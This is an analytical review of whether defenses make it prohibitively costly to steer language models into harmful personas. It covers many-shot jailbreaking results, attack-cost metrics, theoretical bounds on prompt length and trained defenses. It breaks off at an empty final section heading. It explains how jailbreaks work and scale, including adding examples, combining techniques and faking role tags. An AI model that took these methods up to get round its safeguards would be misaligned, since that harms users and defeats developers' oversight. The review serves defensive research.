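# Has any defense made it prohibitively costly to prompt a language model into a harmful character?

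## What it means to prompt a model into a harmful character, and how the cost is counted

A large language model is a program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train these programs further to work as chat assistants. Much of that training is meant to make the assistant harmless, so that it doesn't insult people, endorse cruelty or help anyone build a weapon. The training works in most conversations, but it can fail when the prompt (all the text the model receives before it answers) pushes the model to write as a different sort of speaker.

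A harmful character is a pattern of behavior that a model can still produce even though its developers trained it not to. The character may be insulting, malevolent, or willing to help with harm. In-context elicitation means bringing out such a character through the prompt alone, without changing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training was meant to prevent. Jailbreaks exist, but it is still an open question how much they cost and whether any defense has raised that cost beyond what attackers will accept.

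### Why one model can portray many characters

In pretraining, the first of two training phases, developers feed the model an enormous body of human writing and adjust its weights until it predicts each next token well. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic's alignment researchers, explains why the model learns more than grammar this way, using the example of a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job. To continue the story plausibly, the model needs some representation of what each of them wants and knows. The same is true of a political speech or a quarrel on a web forum. Human writing is full of bullies and swindlers as well as decent people, so a model that predicts it well can write all of these characters.

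In post-training, developers give the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", reinforce the Assistant replies they like and penalize the ones they don't. According to Marks and colleagues, this gives the model a default character without removing the other characters it can play. They note that in 2021 Askell and colleagues got a rudimentary assistant just by putting fourteen example conversations with a helpful Assistant in the prompt. So examples in a prompt could bring out a well-behaved character, and nothing in the method restricts it to good ones.

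There is also evidence from inside the models. Marks and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues, who found a feature inside OpenAI's GPT-4o that strengthens or suppresses misbehavior when researchers turn it up or down. The same feature is active on pretraining text that quotes morally dubious people. Chen and colleagues found directions in a model's activations (its internal numerical states) for traits such as "evil", and training data, instructions and examples in the prompt all move the model along them. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior its character explains. They suspect that some jailbreaks, strings of near-gibberish found by automated search, exploit something more like a bug, because it is hard to see what sort of person such a string would suggest. If so, a defense that dealt perfectly with characters would still leave models open to these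 jailbreaks.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares the model to a performer in improvised theatre, because it starts with a range of possible characters and narrows that range as the dialogue goes on. The prompt selects a character through in-context learning, which Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes as learning from the information in the prompt with no further training.

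Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned the idea into arithmetic. They treat each example in the prompt as evidence about which character is speaking. With N examples, the log odds of the target character against everything else are

log odds = b + γ·N^(1−α)

Here b is the starting point, which is well below zero for a character that post-training has suppressed, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α sets how quickly further examples lose weight. The character takes over when the sum passes zero, at N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)) examples. Behavior barely changes below that point, changes quickly around it, and levels off above it. The team fitted this formula to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, using yes/no questions about psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and two kinds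 of nihilism. Its predictions for held-out data correlated with the model's actual answer probabilities at 0.98. The team chose these personas partly because models pick them up within 128 examples, so the speed of the switch doesn't show how quickly a model would adopt harder ones.

### The baseline: many-shot jailbreaking in 2024

Many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with example exchanges, called shots, in which an assistant misbehaves, so that the model continues the pattern. The attack became practical during 2023, when context windows (the amount of text a model accepts at once) grew from about 4,000 tokens to a million or more in some models. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) measured the attack's effectiveness. The models it tested are now several generations old, but nearly every later claim about raising the cost of eliciting harmful behavior through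 the prompt starts from its results.

They used three kinds of test. The first was a set of requests, in four categories, that AI companies' usage policies forbid. The second was a set of yes/no questions that probe for malign traits such as psychopathy. The third was a set of 568 harmless questions, on topics such as Cantonese opera and buying a guitar, and the model failed if it gave an insulting reply.

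"Many-shot Jailbreaking" reports that the attack on Anthropic's Claude 2.0 failed completely at 5 shots and worked consistently at 256. Success grew with the number of shots, following a power law. On the personality questions, about 128 shots were enough to make all five models tested adopt the malevolent answers: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to need fewer shots than smaller ones, and combining the attack with another known jailbreak could shorten the prompt.

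"Worked consistently" is a generous description of the forbidden requests. The share that Claude 2.0 answered harmfully was:

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

At the longest setting the violent category still failed more often than it succeeded, though none of the four had levelled off.

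Anthropic briefed other developers before publishing and added some mitigations to its own systems, but Bigelow and colleagues still reproduced the underlying effect in late 2025 on small open models from three developers. Against the leading commercial models, attackers now mostly use planted examples in combination with other techniques. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of commercial models by the research organization FAR.AI, lists them among 67 components that attackers combine into jailbreaks.

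### A character is not the same as dangerous information

The insult results look quite different from those in the table. Anil and colleagues report that Claude 2.0's rate of insulting replies passed 50% at around 8 shots and 90% at 256. Deceptive requests needed 128 shots to reach 50%, about 16 times as many as insults.

Some of that gap comes from the scoring. A reply counted as insulting if a language model grader found any part of it "rude, mean or irreverent", and irreverence is an easy standard to meet. The personality questions require only a one-word answer, and agreeing with a callous statement is weak evidence that a model would act callously over a long task. Still, grading seems unlikely to explain all of a sixteenfold difference.

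Someone seeking dangerous information wants particular content, such as a synthesis route or a working exploit, and the reply can be courteous, whereas a harmful character is a manner or a set of dispositions that can show up in a conversation about anything. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) induces personas, including a narcissistic one, with five example exchanges in harmless settings such as daily routines and project management. A filter that looks for weapons content would not flag such a prompt. The two categories do overlap, because a model that has become willing to help with harm has taken on a harmful character by any reasonable definition, though it is only one of the possible harmful characters.

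Most defenses have been scored on whether the model gives out forbidden information. HarmBench and JailbreakBench, the standard public test sets, present forbidden requests and check whether the model complies. Timm and colleagues score only requests about mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks. They argue that developers have put the most effort into these areas, so a model that is weak there is probably weak elsewhere. That seems right, but a model that is strong there may still be weak elsewhere. A system that never gives out a pathogen recipe may still turn into a bully after eight examples, and a weapons test would not reveal it. These tests therefore only partly measure how well a defense prevents harmful characters.

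### The units of cost

Elicitation cost is the resources an attacker needs to succeed. Researchers measure it by prompt length (in shots or tokens), the number of queries to the model, hours of expert work, or dollars. These measures are hard to convert into one another.

Suppose a system can be broken by a single prompt of a couple of hundred examples, close to 70,000 tokens, which is about the longest that Anil and colleagues tried on forbidden requests. The attack uses far more tokens than an ordinary question, which takes a few dozen, but it needs only one query. At an illustrative price of three dollars per million tokens, it costs 21 cents. The expert time depends on whether a person or a program writes the examples. A developer can block this attack by capping prompt length, but not by watching for suspicious runs of repeated queries. Watching for repeated queries can stop an attack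 that sends hundreds of short prompts and adjusts each based on the last reply, which a length cap would not affect.

The usual measure, attack success rate, is the share of attempts in which the model gives the forbidden response, and it hides all of this. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, object that it gives a first-try success the same credit as one that took hundreds of calls, although every extra call is another chance for the operator to notice and step in. Their corrected score gives each success

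1 − 0.2·(K/N)²

where K is the number of extra queries and N the most allowed. The principle is sound, but the 0.2 is their own choice, and it caps the discount at a fifth however long the attack takes. For one of the attacks they tested, the corrected scores on all three models are exactly four fifths of the raw ones, so every success took the maximum penalty. The figure reflects the formula more than the difficulty of the attack.

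Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure an attack by the computation it requires. They adapt the work factor from classical security, which is the effort an adversary needs to break a system. One of their test models was the final version of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and they allowed each attack ten queries per request. An attack that searches for prompts using the model's own gradients needed about 504 trillion arithmetic operations per request, on average, to reach 50% success. One that reuses stock templates needed about 26 trillion. The two attacks would look equal if measured only by queries. The template attack also had a higher success rate after all ten queries, 90% compared with 54%.

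Attackers can choose their method, so a defense should be judged by how much effort the easiest successful attack takes. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a small Qwen model from Alibaba with a version that had extra safety training. For the least computationally demanding of their three attacks, the computation needed to reach 50% success rose from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion operations, about 16%. The gradient attack reached 50% success against the version with extra training, but not against the original.

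*TRACE* (2026) combines cost and success by dividing the average spend per attempt by the success rate. If an attacker uses ten queries on each request and half the requests succeed, each success takes an average of 20 queries. If a defense cuts the success rate to 5% and the attacker still uses ten queries per request, each success takes 200, ten times as many. Any unit works as long as it is the same on both sides of the comparison. The formula is undefined when no attempt succeeds, because the success rate is then zero.

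Dollars are the closest measure of what an attacker weighs. Timm and colleagues estimate the expected spend to find one universal jailbreak, which they define as a single strategy that works on at least 75% of harmful requests in a domain. Their estimate assumes the attacker tries combinations of known techniques at random. When experts chose the combinations instead, they found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks on the models that had any. An hour of skilled work can therefore replace a good deal of computing, but an estimate based on random search doesn't count that work.

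### Adaptive attacks

All these figures depend on who was attacking. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted with knowledge of the particular defense. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested such attacks against twelve published defenses. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

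The earlier evaluations replayed old attack prompts or ran generic search methods on a small budget. This measures how much effort it takes to break a defense the attacker doesn't know about. Once a system is public, attackers find out which defense it uses, and the old estimate no longer applies.

This result is limited evidence about harmful characters, for two reasons. First, several of the twelve defenses were built against prompt injection, where a third party hides instructions in material the model reads for a user, which is a different problem from a user steering the model. Second, Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave themselves ample computing power because they were testing whether each defense could be broken, not how hard it was to break. A defense on their list might have made attacks many times more expensive and still have counted as broken.

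The leaderboard by Timm and colleagues puts a price on jailbreaks but excludes methods that adjust to the target's responses, so its prices apply to attackers who don't adapt in that way.

### Prohibitive and unbounded cost

A cost is prohibitive when it is finite but more than a stated attacker would or could pay. It is unbounded when no prompt succeeds, whatever its length or the effort spent. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should aim for a prohibitive cost, high enough to deter realistic attackers. Which costs are prohibitive depends on the attacker. A teenager who wants a chatbot to swear at a friend may give up after ten minutes, while a state weapons program might spend millions. A modest cost could be enough to deter the teenager, but on the 2024 figures, the teenager's goal was also the cheapest to reach.

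Testing can provide evidence that a cost is prohibitive if capable people try to break the defense and record spending more than the budget in question. Testing alone cannot show that the cost is unbounded. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a classic 1975 security paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, called the prevention of all unauthorized use "a negative kind of requirement". Proving that a system meets it requires showing that every possible threat has been anticipated.

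Published tables can blur the difference. Ehghaghi and colleagues print an infinity sign wherever an attack did not reach 50% success within ten queries, including for one attack that succeeded 42% of the time. Timm and colleagues are more careful where they found no universal jailbreak, giving a lower bound on the cost and noting that the true figure could be any amount higher.

A stronger claim would resemble those in cryptography, where researchers define security against every attacker within a stated limit on computing power, including attackers nobody has thought of yet. Nasr and colleagues contrast this with defenses that only require an attacker to use a cluster of graphics processors for a few days, which anyone can rent.

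## What would have to be true for the cost to be unlimited

Testing cannot show that the cost of prompting a model into a harmful character is unlimited. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that the cost is limited for any model that meets certain assumptions. If such a model still has some chance of showing a harmful behavior, a prompt exists that brings the behavior out, and the paper's estimates put its length at only a few sentences. A defense that makes the cost unlimited has to break one of those assumptions or work outside the model.

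### A model as a mixture of two components

Wolf and colleagues treat the model as a mixture of a harmful component and a well-behaved one. The probability it gives to a text is

P(text) = w·P₋(text) + (1 − w)·P₊(text)

where P₋ is the text's probability under the harmful component, P₊ its probability under the well-behaved one, and w (their α) the weight of the harmful component before the model has read any prompt. It is as if someone tossed a heavily loaded coin at the start and then had one of two authors write everything that followed. On this picture, safety training loads the coin further.

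A prompt is evidence about how the coin fell. By Bayes' rule, after a prompt s the odds on the harmful component are

[w / (1 − w)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

A sentence raises the odds that the harmful author is writing only if that author is more likely than the other to write it.

Wolf and colleagues measure how fast the odds rise using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For each sentence from the harmful component, they divide its probability under that component by its probability under the well-behaved one and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over many such sentences. The proof assumes that this average stays above some value β for every new sentence, however many came before. With natural logarithms, an average sentence multiplies the odds by about 150 if β = 5 and by nearly 500 million if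 β = 20.

The rest of the argument is short. Wolf and colleagues score behavior from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They show that after a prompt s the model's average score differs from the harmful component's by at most 2·[(1 − w)/w]·[P₊(s)/P₋(s)]. Some prompt of n sentences pushes the last ratio below e^(−βn), so the difference shrinks exponentially as the prompt grows. To bring it below a chosen margin ε, this many sentences are enough:

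length = (1/β)·(log 1/w + log 1/ε + log 4)

The team estimated from experiments on Meta's Llama models that log 1/w is between 18 and 30 and β is between 5 and 20. The harmful component therefore starts with a weight between one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. With ε = 0.01, the last two terms add up to about 6, so the length ranges from (18 + 6)/20 = 1.2 sentences to (30 + 6)/5 = 7.2 sentences.

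Suppose a developer makes w a million times smaller. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so the guaranteed prompt grows by 13.8/β sentences, which is between 0.7 and 2.8. If the assumptions hold, an attacker can offset safety training that shrinks w a millionfold by adding at most three sentences.

An existence proof might be of little use to an attacker who can't find the prompt. But Wolf and colleagues show in an appendix that most texts written by the harmful component work as prompts if they are long enough. For one pair of models, they measured β = 20 and a variance of 50 per sentence in the log ratio. With those figures, at least nine in ten such texts work once they are a little over five sentences long.

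### Protective prefixes, conversations and best-of-n sampling

Developers often place fixed text before the user's message to steer the model toward good behavior. In the mixture picture, this prefix is evidence for the well-behaved component, and the attacker has to outweigh it. The prompt length that guarantees a successful attack therefore grows in proportion to the prefix. With the measured values, a ten-sentence prefix adds about 20 sentences to the length that guarantees success nine times in ten. In the team's experiment on Llama 2, however, a default protective prompt delayed the change in behavior by about one sentence.

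The same reasoning applies to a conversation. Each polite reply or refusal becomes part of the text the model reads next, so it works like a prefix, and the user must write enough at every turn to outweigh it. The user writes more in total than for a single prompt, but still a finite amount.

In best-of-n sampling, the system drafts n answers and shows the user only the one that a scoring program rates highest. A harmful answer gets through only if all n drafts are harmful. Wolf and colleagues prove that this adds only (log n)/β sentences to the prompt guaranteed to produce a harmful answer. Drafting a thousand answers would make every request about a thousand times more expensive to serve but lengthen that prompt by at most 1.4 sentences.

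Safety training may help the attacker in one respect. When Wolf and colleagues repeated their experiment on Llama 2 without chat training, β was 1 to 2, about a fifth of its value for the chat version. They conjecture that training lowers w but raises β. This is plausible, because the less likely the well-behaved component is to produce harmful text, the more a harmful sentence reveals about which component produced it. If log 1/w and β both rose fivefold, the main term of the bound would not change. The comparison between the two models isn't clean, though, because the prompts were formatted differently for each.

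### How far the assumptions hold

Any probability distribution can be split into two, so describing the model as a mixture is a weak assumption by itself. The stronger assumption is that w is fixed. However long a harmful text becomes, the model must give it at least w times the probability that the harmful component does. The harmful component must also stay harmful after every possible prompt. A model that became steadily less likely to continue misbehaving the longer the misbehavior went on would not meet these conditions, and the proof doesn't rule out building one.

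Wolf and colleagues tested this with stand-ins, because nobody can extract the two components from a real model. They trained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat on a few hundred statements expressing a bad trait and treated it as the harmful component, with the original chat model as the well-behaved one. The chat model kept behaving well however much harmful text it read. In a second experiment, the same chat model represented the whole mixture, and it began behaving badly after a few sentences. The team had formatted the prompts differently in the two experiments. A result that depends so heavily on formatting is hard to reconcile with a single fixed w and β.

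The second experiment roughly matched the theory's prediction. On the fitted curve, the switch came at about three sentences, and the replies turned bad at around that length. But the team reports the full experiment for only two traits, related to agreeableness and opposition to immigration, and it judged each reply only by its first sentence.

The many-shot results from 2024 also fit poorly with a β of 5 or more, since Claude 2.0 needed from about 8 to more than 100 shots before it misbehaved half the time. This suggests that each further example adds less evidence than the one before, though it doesn't refute the estimate, because the models and prompts were different. Wolf and colleagues allow for that decline in another appendix. If the evidence in the n-th sentence falls off as β/n^η, with η between 0 and 1, the total evidence still grows without limit, roughly as β·n^(1−η). The formula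 that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to Llama 3.1 has the same form.

The attacker needs a much longer prompt if the evidence from each successive sentence falls off. Take β = 5, log 1/w = 18 and ε = 0.01, so the attacker needs 24 units of evidence. If every sentence counts equally, that takes 4.8 sentences, or 7.6 if w is a million times smaller. With η = 0.5, it takes 23 sentences, or 57 with the smaller w. Suppressing the harmful component therefore lengthens the required prompt much more when η = 0.5, though the length is still finite. If η were greater than 1, the total evidence would be finite however long the prompt, and with a small enough w no prompt of this kind could bring out the harmful component.

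### From the power law to a number of shots

Anil and colleagues came at the same problem from measurement. To their many-shot results they fitted the curve

NLL = C·n^(−a) + K

Here n is the number of shots. NLL, the negative log-likelihood, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to a particular harmful answer, averaged over many questions, so a lower NLL means a more likely answer. C sets the starting difficulty (its logarithm is the intercept), the exponent a sets how quickly the model learns from further shots, and the NLL never falls below K.

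Suppose that an attack counts as successful once the NLL falls to some threshold τ. Putting τ on the left-hand side and solving for n gives

n = (C / (τ − K))^(1/a)

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the formula. The threshold is τ = 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 37% for a one-word harmful answer.

| Case | C | a | K | Shots needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 64 |
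| C doubled | 16 | 0.5 | 0 | 256 |
| a halved | 8 | 0.25 | 0 | 4,096 |
| a cut to a fifth | 8 | 0.1 | 0 | about 1.07 billion |
| K just below the threshold | 8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 6,400 |
| K at or above the threshold | 8 | 0.5 | 1 or more | no number is enough |

Doubling C multiplies the number of shots an attacker needs by 2^(1/a), which is 4 here. But Anil and colleagues point out that the attacker can undo this by adding a second jailbreak that lowers C. They also found that safety training mostly raised C and left a and K roughly unchanged.

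Lowering the exponent a raises the cost far more, and against this attack an exponent of 0.1 would be nearly as good as zero. The attack would then need about a billion shots. The longest prompts in the paper used roughly 340 tokens per shot, so the full prompt would come to about 365 billion tokens, while the largest context window mentioned in the paper holds 10 million. Even if a model could accept such a prompt, it would cost about $1.1 million at three dollars per million tokens.

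K is easy to mistake for safety because the NLL covers the exact wording of one harmful answer, summed over all its tokens. Someone who asks about guitars can be insulted in countless ways, so any particular insult is very improbable even from a model that is certain to be insulting. In the tests on Claude 2.0, the NLL of the insulting replies exceeded 100, a probability below one in 10^43, but the model still insulted the user about half the time after 8 shots.

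The NLL is really the sum of two parts:

NLL = −log P(some harmful answer) − log P(this wording, given a harmful answer)

Only the first part of the floor protects anyone. The second part is the ordinary unpredictability of language, which the threshold τ has to allow for. Yes/no personality questions leave almost no choice of wording, so K is easier to interpret there. The models that Anil and colleagues tested gave the malevolent answer almost every time, so the protective part of their floor must have been near zero.

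### Two curves that are hard to tell apart

The basic mixture theory and the power law can't both be exactly right. In the mixture theory, if every example carries the same amount of evidence, the NLL (leaving aside the part due to wording) falls linearly until the harmful component dominates, then drops exponentially toward zero. Under a power law, it falls fast at first and then more and more slowly.

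The data so far barely separate the proposed formulas. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derives a curve from Bayes' rule and compares it with the power law and two other formulas. On seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the average errors of the four curves lay between 0.160 and 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The Bayesian curve did best on small models trained from scratch on artificial data, when the team fitted each formula to the first 5% of the points and predicted the rest. Arora and colleagues conclude that their results are compatible with a Bayesian account but don't prove it.

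Curves that match up to 200 shots can differ widely at 10,000, and any claim that the cost is unlimited depends on what happens beyond the measured range. Research on repeated attempts, where an attacker sends many variations of one request until one works, shows how badly such extrapolation can fail. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes two findings from 2024, one on mathematical problems and one on jailbreaks, in which the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power law in the number of attempts.

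*Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports a longer run of 10,000 attempts, compared with the usual 100. A power law requires a constant exponent, but in this run the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000, with no sign of settling. Extrapolating from the first few attempts would have greatly overestimated the cost of the attack. Toward the end of the run the curve changed shape again, which the paper attributes to the limited number of test requests rather than to the model.

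### Four routes to an unbounded cost

One way to make the cost unlimited is to remove the harmful component, so that w = 0 and a prompt has nothing to amplify. *Mission Impossible* (2024) argues against expecting this. In its statistical framework, a pretrained model that performs well will inevitably be able to produce the kinds of behavior found in its training text, including harmful ones. Developers could filter harmful behavior out of that text, but a model that had never read about bullies would probably be worse at recognizing one.

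Ordinary safety training doesn't seem to bring w to zero. Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. Tuning lowered the starting probability of harmful behavior, but the model still behaved harmfully when the prompt contained enough examples. In their small artificial models, heavier training eventually made the models worse at the disfavored behavior, although one of the two training methods also damaged the favored behavior. They suggest that real instruction tuning may use too little computation, relative to pretraining, to have this effect. Intervening directly on a model's internal states might not remove the component either. In Bigelow and colleagues' account, this steering shifts the starting odds, and further examples can outweigh any finite shift.

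A second route is to stop the model from learning harmful behavior from examples, so that a = 0, but models seem to learn useful things from examples in the same way. Anil and colleagues found similar power laws on six harmless tests, including trivia and logic questions. To explain the exponent, they built a toy model in which a single attention head (a part of the network that gathers information from earlier text) averages the information from each example. The gap between the average and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n if the examples are identical and 1/√n if they vary, as with sample averages generally, so averaging alone gives exponents of 1 and ½. A defense would have to switch off the averaging for harmful examples and leave it on for all the others. Even then, it would address only many-shot prompts, and other kinds of jailbreak might still work.

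Third, the protective part of the floor could be so high that long prompts never reach the threshold. But an attacker can keep trying, and if the best prompt works with probability p, success takes about 1/p attempts on average. A protective floor of 1 allows success about once in three attempts, a floor of 10 about once in 22,000, and a floor of 20 about once in 485 million. The last would be prohibitive for almost anyone, but it is still finite. The cost is unlimited only if the probability is exactly zero. The formula that language models normally use to turn scores into probabilities never produces a zero, though the software around the model can discard the least likely tokens before picking one.

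The remaining option is to block the exchange from outside the model. Wolf and colleagues' theorems are about the answers a model gives with its weights fixed, so they don't cover a system that can decline to return any answer. Their best-of-n proof assumes a perfect judge, and the defense fails only because the system must show the user one of the n drafts even when all of them are harmful. If the judge could withhold every draft, the attacker would get nothing. But real classifiers make mistakes that attackers can look for.

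A cap on prompt length is the simplest external block, and Wolf and colleagues mention it as a possible guardrail. By their estimates, it might have to be as short as a sentence or two. At the starting point in the table above, it would have to be under 64 shots, or about 22,000 tokens, which would rule out much of the work that long context windows are for. A cap is more practical once another defense has lengthened the prompt an attack needs. With a = 0.25, the 4,096 shots would take about 1.4 million tokens, so a limit of one million would block the attack until someone found a way to lower C.

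## Training the model to resist many-shot prompts

A cap on prompt length could be looser if models learned more slowly from bad examples. The obvious way to slow this learning is to put many-shot prompts into the training data and reward a good reply at the end. Anthropic's researchers tried this in 2024. The attack then needed more examples to start working, but each further example strengthened it as much as before. In 2025, two researchers trained a small open model in much the same way, and the attack nearly stopped working at the lengths they tested.

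### Anthropic's experiments in 2024

Anil and colleagues first tested ordinary safety training, which contained no many-shot prompts. They measured the many-shot curve at several points during supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate good replies, and during reinforcement learning, where it writes its own replies and another model scores them. Both kinds of training raised the intercept for insults and deceptive answers but did not lower the exponent.

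Some of the rise in the intercept could have been an artifact. Reinforcement learning can make a model concentrate its probability on fewer wordings, which lowers the probability of almost any text written by someone else, harmful or not. To test this, the team spread the model's probabilities out again. The intercept came down only slightly, so this effect explains little of the rise.

They then included the attack in supervised training. In each prompt, the example questions, the example answers and the final question could each be harmless or harmful, which gives eight combinations. The final answer was always harmless. Training prompts had 1 to 10 examples, and test prompts had up to 30. After about a billion tokens of training, the intercept had risen again and the exponent was largely unchanged.

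After this training, harmful examples in a prompt still made harmful answers more likely. But when a prompt contained only harmless answers, adding more of them no longer made another harmless answer more likely. This could mean that the training damaged in-context learning, but Anil and colleagues favor the simpler explanation that the model already expected a harmless answer and had nothing left to learn from the examples. They don't report repeating their trivia and logic tests on the trained model, which would have helped to show which explanation is right.

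Reinforcement learning also raised the intercept without changing the exponent, even when the team varied the share of attack prompts in the training mix. The team replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with many-shot attacks of up to 10 examples, and the model received a low score if an attack succeeded. The model was a smaller one from the Claude 2.0 family, or Claude Instant according to an earlier version of the paper by Anil and colleagues.

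In these experiments, Anil and colleagues measured the probability of particular harmful answers, not how often the trained models misbehaved when writing freely. The higher intercept may have stopped most attacks at 30 shots, and they accept that this could be enough for a model with a limited context window. But they objected that a longer prompt, or a second jailbreak added to the first, would undo the gain.

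### Training on recoveries

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, tried again with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Panickssery had also worked on the 2024 paper.

A chat model reads a conversation as one text, in which role tags separate the user's words from the assistant's. During post-training, the text under the assistant's tag is usually well behaved. A many-shot prompt puts bad behavior there instead, and the model continues as that assistant. To teach the model to break off, each new training example contained an attack prompt with 8 to 49 answered harmful requests, or 8 to 65 insults, followed by a good reply. The model was trained only on that last reply, not on the bad ones before it.

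Half of the attack prompts used the real role tags, and the other half used imitation tags inside the user's message. The training set also included ordinary conversations, to keep the model's normal manner, and some number-sequence puzzles, to keep its ability to learn from examples. The set had about 4,000 items, and the model went through it once.

They tested the result on four sets of attacks. Harmful1 and Insults used new examples from the same sources as the training data, while Harmful2 and Harmful3 used examples from other sources. Two other language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, judged whether each reply was appropriate. The table gives the share of replies judged appropriate at 48 shots, or 28 for Harmful3, and shows a range where the judges differed.

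| Test set | Original model, real tags | Original model, imitation tags | Trained model, real tags | Trained model, imitation tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful1 | 54–56% | 99% | 98% | 97–98% |
| Harmful2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful3 | 78–79% | 100% | 96% | 99–100% |
| Insults | 3–4% | 27–46% | 97–100% | 98–99% |

The Insults row is the most relevant to harmful characters. Four examples were enough to make about 42% of the original model's replies inappropriate. After training, the model passed 97 to 100% of the time with 48 examples and did equally well with none, so the few remaining failures may be unrelated to the attack.

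The training also helped with the two unfamiliar sets of harmful requests. But the model was both trained and tested on insults, and nobody checked whether it would also resist examples of other characters, such as narcissistic or cruel ones.

### What happened to the slope

For each attack, the researchers plotted the logarithm of the NLL per token against the logarithm of the number of shots. The next table gives each slope as the change per doubling of the number of shots. A negative slope means the harmful answer became more likely as shots were added.

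| Test set | Original model, imitation tags | Trained model, imitation tags | Trained model, real tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful1 | −0.022 | −0.013 | −0.011 |
| Harmful2 | −0.003 | +0.003 | +0.010 |
| Harmful3 | −0.007 | +0.001 | +0.002 |
| Insults | −0.013 | +0.005 | +0.001 |

These slopes are all small because most of a long answer's NLL comes from its exact wording, which the examples barely affect. A small slope does not guarantee safety. With real tags, the original model's slope on Insults was also −0.013, yet it insulted nearly everyone at 48 shots. The slopes are mainly useful for comparing attacks on the same test set.

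On three of the four sets, the slope went from negative to slightly positive, so within the tested range more bad examples made a bad answer a little less likely. Wolf and colleagues' proof that a long enough prompt will bring out a harmful behavior assumes this doesn't happen. This model seems to have learned to respond to repeated misbehavior in the prompt by behaving well. If that held at every prompt length, many-shot prompts would never work on it, though other jailbreaks still might.

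Harmful1 is the exception, which is odd because its examples came from a source the model had trained on. The slope for imitation tags fell by only about 40% on this set. The 2024 finding partly holds here, because the attack still gets stronger with length, though more slowly.

Ackerman and Panickssery also tried training the model to predict the misbehaving assistant's replies as well as its own good one, hoping this would help it distinguish the character in the user's text from itself. This training flattened the slopes very effectively, and the model's replies looked fine in testing. They dropped the idea because the model might have been learning to misbehave.

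### Removing the role tags

A company that hosts a model can sanitize inputs by deleting any role tags from the user's text before the model reads it. An attacker then has to mark the fake conversation some other way, such as with imitation tags. Ackerman and Panickssery report that input sanitization without any training stopped nearly every attack on the three harmful-request sets.

It was much less effective against insults. The original model still gave an inappropriate reply in 54 to 73% of cases at 48 shots, and the slope did not change. At four shots, imitation tags worked about as well as real ones.

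Anil and colleagues had already found in 2024, also using insults, that changing the tags moved the intercept but not the slope. In their tests, the changed tags made the attack somewhat stronger, perhaps because safety training had never covered that format. They also found that the model's internal activations for unfamiliar tags came to resemble those for the real ones over the first few exchanges. The two papers reach different conclusions about whether imitation tags help or hurt the attacker, but neither gives much reason to rely on sanitization against an insulting character.

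Sanitization also depends on someone controlling what reaches the model. Anyone who downloads an open model can format the prompt as they like. They can also reverse the safety training by fine-tuning the model again, as Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge.

### Side effects

The training would be of little use if it made the model refuse everything or left it unable to learn from a prompt. Ackerman and Panickssery tested for over-refusal with 200 requests that a model should refuse and 200 that only sound dangerous. After training, the model refused fewer of the harmless requests than before and about as many of the harmful ones.

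The test of in-context learning was a parity task, in which each example pairs a row of sixteen ones and zeros with a row of the words "evens" and "odds". The prompt never states the rule, so the model has to work it out from the examples. The trained model did as well as the original with up to 64 examples. This is good evidence that the training didn't switch off in-context learning, which was the main worry about lowering the exponent. But this is only one artificial task, and the training set included number puzzles meant to protect this ability. A developer would want to know whether the model can still pick up an unusual writing style, or a harmless but blunt character, from examples.

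The training may have made the model's replies worse in long, friendly conversations. When the judges saw the two models' replies side by side, they preferred the original's. In the printed samples, the trained model tends to answer in a short paragraph where the original gives a list. When the judges rated replies to real user conversations one at a time, one judge passed 88% of the trained model's replies and 93% of the original's, while the other passed 69% and 78%. Ackerman and Panickssery treat the models as equal here because neither gap is statistically significant, but the second judge's results don't rule out a drop as large as 21 percentage points. The researchers expect that more varied ordinary conversations in the training data would fix the change in style.

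### Why the two papers disagree

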